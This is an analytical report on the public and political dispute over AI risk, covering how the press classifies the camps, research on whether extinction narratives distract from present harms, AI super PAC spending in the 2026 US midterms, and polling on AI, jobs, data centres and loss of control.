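There is much less evidence on temperament. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood and says he is "mildly depressed". FRI noticed that its skeptics met more deadlines and answered more emails, and wondered whether they were more conscientious. Some early readers of its report guessed that the worried participants were more open to new experiences. Nobody in these studies took a personality test, so these are ideas for further research.

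There is a little more evidence about self-interest. After allowing for topic, gender and date, the figures from Koçak and colleagues imply that industry leaders on the podcast had about 2.8 times the odds that academics had of reaching an optimistic rather than a pessimistic conclusion. This covers all their opinions about AI's effects, not only existential risk. The difference could be explained by money, by experience of building products that work, or by optimists being more likely to start companies. Researchers would need to follow people's views before and after they changed jobs to tell these explanations apart.

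The effect of social group is just as hard to isolate, because FRI drew the worried group largely from one community and the skeptics mostly from another. The groups therefore differed in training and ways of reasoning as well as membership. FRI did find that people in both groups would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. That could be conformity, but FRI thinks it more likely that people trust their peers' judgement and would assume that something important had happened to convince them.

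FRI could partly separate group loyalty from judgement by giving all participants the same new evidence but telling a random half how their peers had responded. Most of FRI's forecasting questions resolve by 2030, and the answers will show which group better predicted the near future. A forecaster who correctly predicts what AI will be able to do in 2030 could still be wrong about whether people will keep it under control in 2080.

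## How do the press, campaigns and voters see the dispute?

Journalists have often described the dispute as a fight between two camps, though specialists disagree about AI in many overlapping ways. The two-camp account spread widely after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and he returned five days later. The next month, NBC Los Angeles carried a CNBC guide that presented the crisis as a clash between effective accelerationists and "decels", people who want to slow AI down because of its risks.

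Some directors worried about how fast OpenAI was moving, but it is much less clear whether that worry led them to dismiss Altman. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in him, and that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. The finding is open to doubt because OpenAI chose the firm and published only a summary, but it counts against describing the dismissal as a conflict between safety and speed.

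Altman did not fit neatly on either side. In April 2023 he told an audience at MIT that he wanted more caution and rigour on safety, but thought the letter asking for a six-month pause was a poor way to get them. Christine Parthemore, a former Pentagon official whom CNBC interviewed for the guide, feared "mass scale death" if AI oversaw nuclear weapons, but said slowing down was "not part of the solution set".

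Effective accelerationists chose their own name, while "decel" and "doomer" are labels used mostly by opponents. David Sacks refers to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Africanews reports in an AFP guide that accelerationists call the other side a well-financed doomsday "cult". After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about superintelligence, the Defense Department called for "Americanism, not effective altruism" in a post, Texas Public Radio reports. Effective altruism is a movement to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, and its donors have funded a lot of AI safety research.

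AFP uses the heading "doomers" for Eliezer Yudkowsky, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei. The word is particularly misleading because it suggests someone who expects disaster. Of the three, only Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is almost certain. Bengio thinks it is unlikely, though far too likely to ignore, and Amodei expects enormous benefits if people are careful.

### Three maps of one argument

In September 2026 NPR, AFP and the *New York Times* each published a guide to the people in the dispute and their positions. All three guides list Marc Andreessen, Sacks and Jensen Huang as favoring speed, but they agree much less about everyone else.

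AFP's guide lists Amodei as a doomer, and the New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* lists him under "slow down". NPR, in a guide that Texas Public Radio carried, associates him with effective altruism and puts people such as Geoffrey Hinton in a separate group, the "safetyists". According to NPR, effective altruists mainly fund safety work, while safetyists do the research and campaign for regulation. NPR lists Yudkowsky as an effective altruist, but he is a researcher who campaigns, so by NPR's own definition he belongs with Hinton.

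AFP places Altman in a cautious middle with Google, Microsoft and Amazon, companies that talk about safety while keeping regulation to a minimum. The *Times* lists him as having "shifted". He favoured regulation in 2023, by mid-2025 had come to expect gradual and manageable progress, and said in September 2026 that it might be time to slow down.

The *Times* also lists Elon Musk as having shifted, which is harder to justify. Musk has long put the chance of AI "going bad" at 10 to 20%, and he was arguing with Larry Page about safeguards more than a decade ago. But his conduct changed. He founded an AI company and spent heavily to elect a president who opposes regulation. Amodei did change his mind about pace between 2023 and 2026, but the *Times* doesn't list him as having shifted.

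The *Times* sorts executives by how fast they want AI to develop and politicians by whether they want to regulate it, which is a different question. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, appears under "regulate" although he wants a "light touch". Sacks, who also wants a light-touch federal approach, appears under "speed up". Both descriptions are fair, but a reader who took the headings as one scale would think the two men disagree more than they do.

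### People outside the two camps

AI ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software, mass surveillance, low pay for data workers and environmental damage from computing. They fit neither camp in this dispute. Many of them doubt that superintelligence is coming, which puts them close to the group Max Tegmark calls techno-skeptics, but they want much stricter rules than Andreessen would accept. Someone could share Yann LeCun's doubts about runaway AI and still agree with Hinton that companies need regulating.

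*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how AI ethics researchers fell out with alignment researchers. Some of the sharpest criticism of the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for an AI pause came from ethics researchers, who thought it neglected people AI was already hurting. They accuse alignment researchers of inventing probabilities without evidence, of coming from a narrow and privileged group, and of drawing money and attention away from present problems. Alignment researchers reply that their critics dismiss the danger with insults instead of arguments, and that fixing biased software while ignoring uncontrollable AI is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

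Bristow and colleagues set out these stereotypes to reject them. They do find that alignment researchers and ethics researchers disagree about values and about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Alignment researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off. Values seem to matter more in this disagreement than in the one between optimists and pessimists about existential risk.

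The two groups want many of the same things. Both think companies neglect their responsibilities, and both support impact assessments and strong regulation. An outside auditor with access to a company's models could look for racial bias and deceptive behaviour in the same audit. The groups can still compete for the auditor's time, since they may disagree about what to check first.

Security expert Bruce Schneier divided the debate differently in 2023. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, published on Schneier on Security, sorts the participants into "doomsayers", who fear extinction, "reformers", who want to fix present injustices, and "warriors", who talk about national security and competition with China. The essay openly sides with the reformers. It discusses Altman among the warriors, because he asked for rules against criminals and terrorists that would also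 have protected OpenAI from startups. This is a third classification of Altman, different from AFP's and the *Times*'s.

Schneier's scheme is good at showing how people use the language of safety, ethics or security to claim authority over AI. But it does not properly account for those who simply think AI will make people better off, so it would be a poor guide to Andreessen's manifesto, published the same autumn.

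The two-camp story also leaves out populists. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, appeared together at a conference in Washington in September 2026 to demand restrictions on AI. Both distrust the companies that build it. Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson also worry about jobs, children and religious values. Sanders has proposed a moratorium on new data centres and a one-time 50% tax on leading AI companies, with the money going into a public fund. The two disagree about China. Sanders wants a treaty with it, while Bannon wants to cut it off from American AI completely.

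Some people want both speed and safeguards. The *Times* describes Demis Hassabis as a cautious optimist who supported Amodei's call but thought the details needed work. Satya Nadella supports "deliberate pacing" while urging every industry to adopt AI. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, wants rules for particular uses but no general slowdown. A person can consistently want hospitals to adopt today's AI faster and companies to train future AI more slowly, but can't express that view by choosing between "accelerate" and "decelerate". Still, all three men have products to sell, and their positions could be called fence-sitting.

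### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The press has often complained that talk of AI doomsday distracts from present risks. In 2023, *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, also cites a *Washington Post* article that called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical".

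Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

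Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about bias, misinformation and lost jobs did not consistently fall. People in all groups thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result points the other way, but it was probably a fluke. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, about three would look significant by chance even if no effect existed. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

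The study is good evidence about readers' attitudes but little evidence about money or political attention, which ethics researchers complain about at least as much. Readers can worry about two things at once, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. If an editor runs a story on extinction instead of one on a faulty welfare algorithm, an experiment that shows people one kind of headline can't detect the loss. The participants were also volunteers from an online panel who read the headlines once, and months of coverage might affect people differently.

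*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a response by a writer who takes existential risk seriously, treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The data don't support a conclusion that strong. The piece is fairer in criticizing Hoes for announcing that the results showed people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom", a loaded phrase for a neutral finding. In remarks published by the University of Zurich, Gilardi says the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

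There is less systematic evidence about what journalists print. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 analysis of British headlines by Roe and Perkins to support the claim that alarmist coverage often draws on existential themes. Headlines exaggerate more than the articles beneath them, and the analysis predates the 2026 agent incidents, which gave reporters concrete cause for alarm. Specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* blamed films and science fiction for polarising views of AI and distracting people from what it could do at the time. Bristow and colleagues add that media companies profit from dramatic stories about extinction.

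Dramatic stories may still be a poor way to win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture exponential growth. They report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for campaign groups and a communications agency, so they have practical experience of persuasion but also an interest in selling a strategy.

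### Money in the 2026 midterms

Both sides of the argument over regulation spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. A syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit gives their totals.

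| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Share who won | 85% | 59% |
| Average spending per candidate | About $1.1 million | About $3.7 million |

The totals are rough. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counts only $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Part of the gap may come from spending outside those races, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the election for governor of Florida.

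Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't show that its money was more effective or that voters preferred its policies, because it backed many candidates who were going to win anyway. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. Even if its advertisements change nobody's vote, it should expect

40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.5 = 43.2

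wins out of 48, or 90%. The numbers are invented, but they give a better record than Leading the Future's.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows the same effect with real results from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. The candidates it backed won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of 18 competitive ones, a success rate of 91% overall and 56% where the money might have mattered. Across AI and cryptocurrency groups, White finds that most of the money in races it could have influenced went to candidates who lost.

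Spending on safe seats can still make sense, because a donor who helps a member of Congress win easily may get a hearing later. Opponents of regulation also only need to block a bill, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation can't pass the Senate without 60 votes.

#### The Bores primary

The largest fight was in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal records to put the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries.

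Bores lost, and NDTV Profit calls his defeat perhaps Leading the Future's highest-profile achievement. But Micah Lasher, who beat him, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between regulation and no regulation. Other legislators may have learned from Bores's defeat that writing an AI law is politically risky. The defeat also mobilised supporters of safety rules and angered OpenAI's employees. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned donation of $25 million, although he had given the same amount earlier in the year.

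Leading the Future became more careful afterwards. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

#### South Carolina and the Democratic wave

The biggest exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future backed the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. The group spent more than $4.1 million according to NDTV Profit, or $4.8 million according to Stan. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a strongly Republican state.

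Public First called the national results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The same caution applies to its own successes, which include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who led work on Colorado's AI law. Both are Democrats, and Democrats did well almost everywhere. According to Stan, most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which AI network had backed them, which suggests that party mattered more than AI money. To measure the money's effect, researchers would have to compare similar races with and without it.

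Winning candidates don't always agree with their backers. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom Leading the Future supported generously, wants federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, the Republican it backed in Florida, endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

Leading the Future and Public First have similar sources of money. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it goes to elections. Both networks promote AI but disagree about its regulation. No comparable fund represents the many voters who seem to want less AI.

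### What voters say about AI

NDTV Profit's report also covers an NBC exit poll from the November election, in which two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Optimism was higher in some other recent polls and lower in others, mostly because the pollsters asked different questions.

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October survey for ABC News and the *Washington Post*. NBC News (2026) polled registered voters in late February and early March, and Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports the results. Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works for Democrats, ran an online survey in January. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) is from TechNet, a trade group for technology companies.

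| Sponsor and date | Who answered | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC and other news organisations, November 2026 | People who voted | Whether AI will harm or help society more | About 67% harm |
| ABC News and *Washington Post*, October 2026 | American adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |
| NBC News, February and March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 57% risks, 34% benefits |
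| Blue Rose Research, January 2026 | 8,559 people in online panels | AI's long-term effect on society as a whole | 39% pessimistic, 18% optimistic |
| TechNet, November 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | The effect of AI tools on people's own lives | 55% optimistic |

The rise from 57% negative in March to 67% in November may overstate how much opinion worsened. In March, 9% of the sample chose neither answer, and 63% of those who did choose thought the risks were greater. If the November exit poll offered only two answers, as exit polls often do, opinion may hardly have moved. The two polls also covered different people, since many registered voters stay at home in midterms.

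The gap between TechNet's 55% and Blue Rose's 18% comes mostly from wording. People rate AI more favorably for their own lives than for society. In the October poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 42% said it was good for society. Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* reports a similar gap for November 2025, with 50% calling AI good in daily life and 37% calling it good for society. A techno-optimist could say that people trust what they have experienced and fear what they have only heard about. Another possible explanation is that people like a useful product and have correctly noticed that it harms others.

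Sponsors influence poll results by choosing what to ask. In the same week as TechNet's survey, the progressive campaign group Demand Progress asked likely voters whether they trusted AI companies to give safety enough priority. According to Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), 12% did and 70% did not. Both surveys can be accurate, because a person may enjoy a chatbot and distrust the company that makes it. Each sponsor published the finding that helped its case.

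Headlines simplify further. The title of Sledge's article ended with "Everyone Hates AI", but in the same month 42% of Americans polled by ABC said AI was good for society.

People who dislike AI also don't necessarily vote on the issue. In June, only 1% of voters named AI as their most important issue and 3% as their second, according to Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). Blue Rose had ranked it 29th of 39 issues in January, although its importance had risen faster than any other issue's. Exit polls can't show whether it climbed higher by November. NBC asked voters to choose the country's most important problem from six answers, and AI wasn't one of them, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump*, a Romanian report.

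### Data centres, jobs and loss of control

Voters cared about data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of people in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Three-quarters would oppose one in their community. Voters also approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports similar findings, but may not be independent confirmation because NBC ran its poll jointly with other news organisations.

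Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by academics for The Conversation, makes the same case from their own survey of 1,000 adults in August. Opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party and ideology. This is a correlation, and some voters may have adopted their party's view of data centres rather than chosen a party because of it. Other issues mattered more to voters. In CBS News (2026) exit polls, about nine in ten called the cost of living and government corruption major factors.

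Campaign groups have also been quick to take up the issue. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on data centres in battleground areas. Climate Power, which sponsored the poll, had urged candidates to campaign on data centres.

People can oppose a data centre without wanting safer AI. When the academics asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% higher bills. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its makers. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) also reports growing concern about AI's environmental impact. A company could answer most of these objections by making its buildings quieter, supplying its own power and using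 less water, without making the models it trains there any safer.

Those answers may understate the link, though. CBS News found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who expect it to help are more open to them. A person who dislikes AI in general might still mention water first, because it is a respectable reason to oppose a nearby building.

Many Americans expect AI to cut jobs, but fewer fear for their own. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the Fox poll of November 2025, 58% of voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, but only 12% of workers were extremely concerned about losing theirs. In Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, from April 2026, more voters said AI hurts than helps in five of six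 areas, including job creation and privacy. The exception was American competitiveness with other countries, where 38% said it helps and 32% said it hurts. Competitiveness is the part of the techno-optimist case that Sacks and Trump emphasise most.

Loss of control frightens fewer people than lost jobs do, but the numbers are still large. In the October ABC poll, respondents rated several dangers, and these are the shares who called each one a "high risk":

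| Possible result of AI's growth | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People can't make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

Nearly the same share, 34%, saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier. It is hard to know what respondents meant by a high risk of extinction. Many people may use "high risk" for any danger that seems serious, whatever its probability. Someone who believed extinction was more likely than not would presumably rank AI above inflation, and in June almost nobody did.

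A different question produced a higher figure. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a poll from early March, 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, and 47% were not. With about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on that five-point lead is roughly six points, so the poll can't show which side was larger. Voters can also be concerned about an outcome without seeing a high risk of it, and people could survive a loss of control.

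The party pattern differed too. In March, 58% of Republicans and 61% of Trump's strongest supporters worried that AI would take control, which put them among the most worried voters. In October, only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. The change in wording could explain this if conservatives fear being ruled by machines more than extinction. But Trump had also called warnings about AI a "hoax" before the October poll, and some of his supporters may have followed him. Asking the March question again would help separate these explanations.
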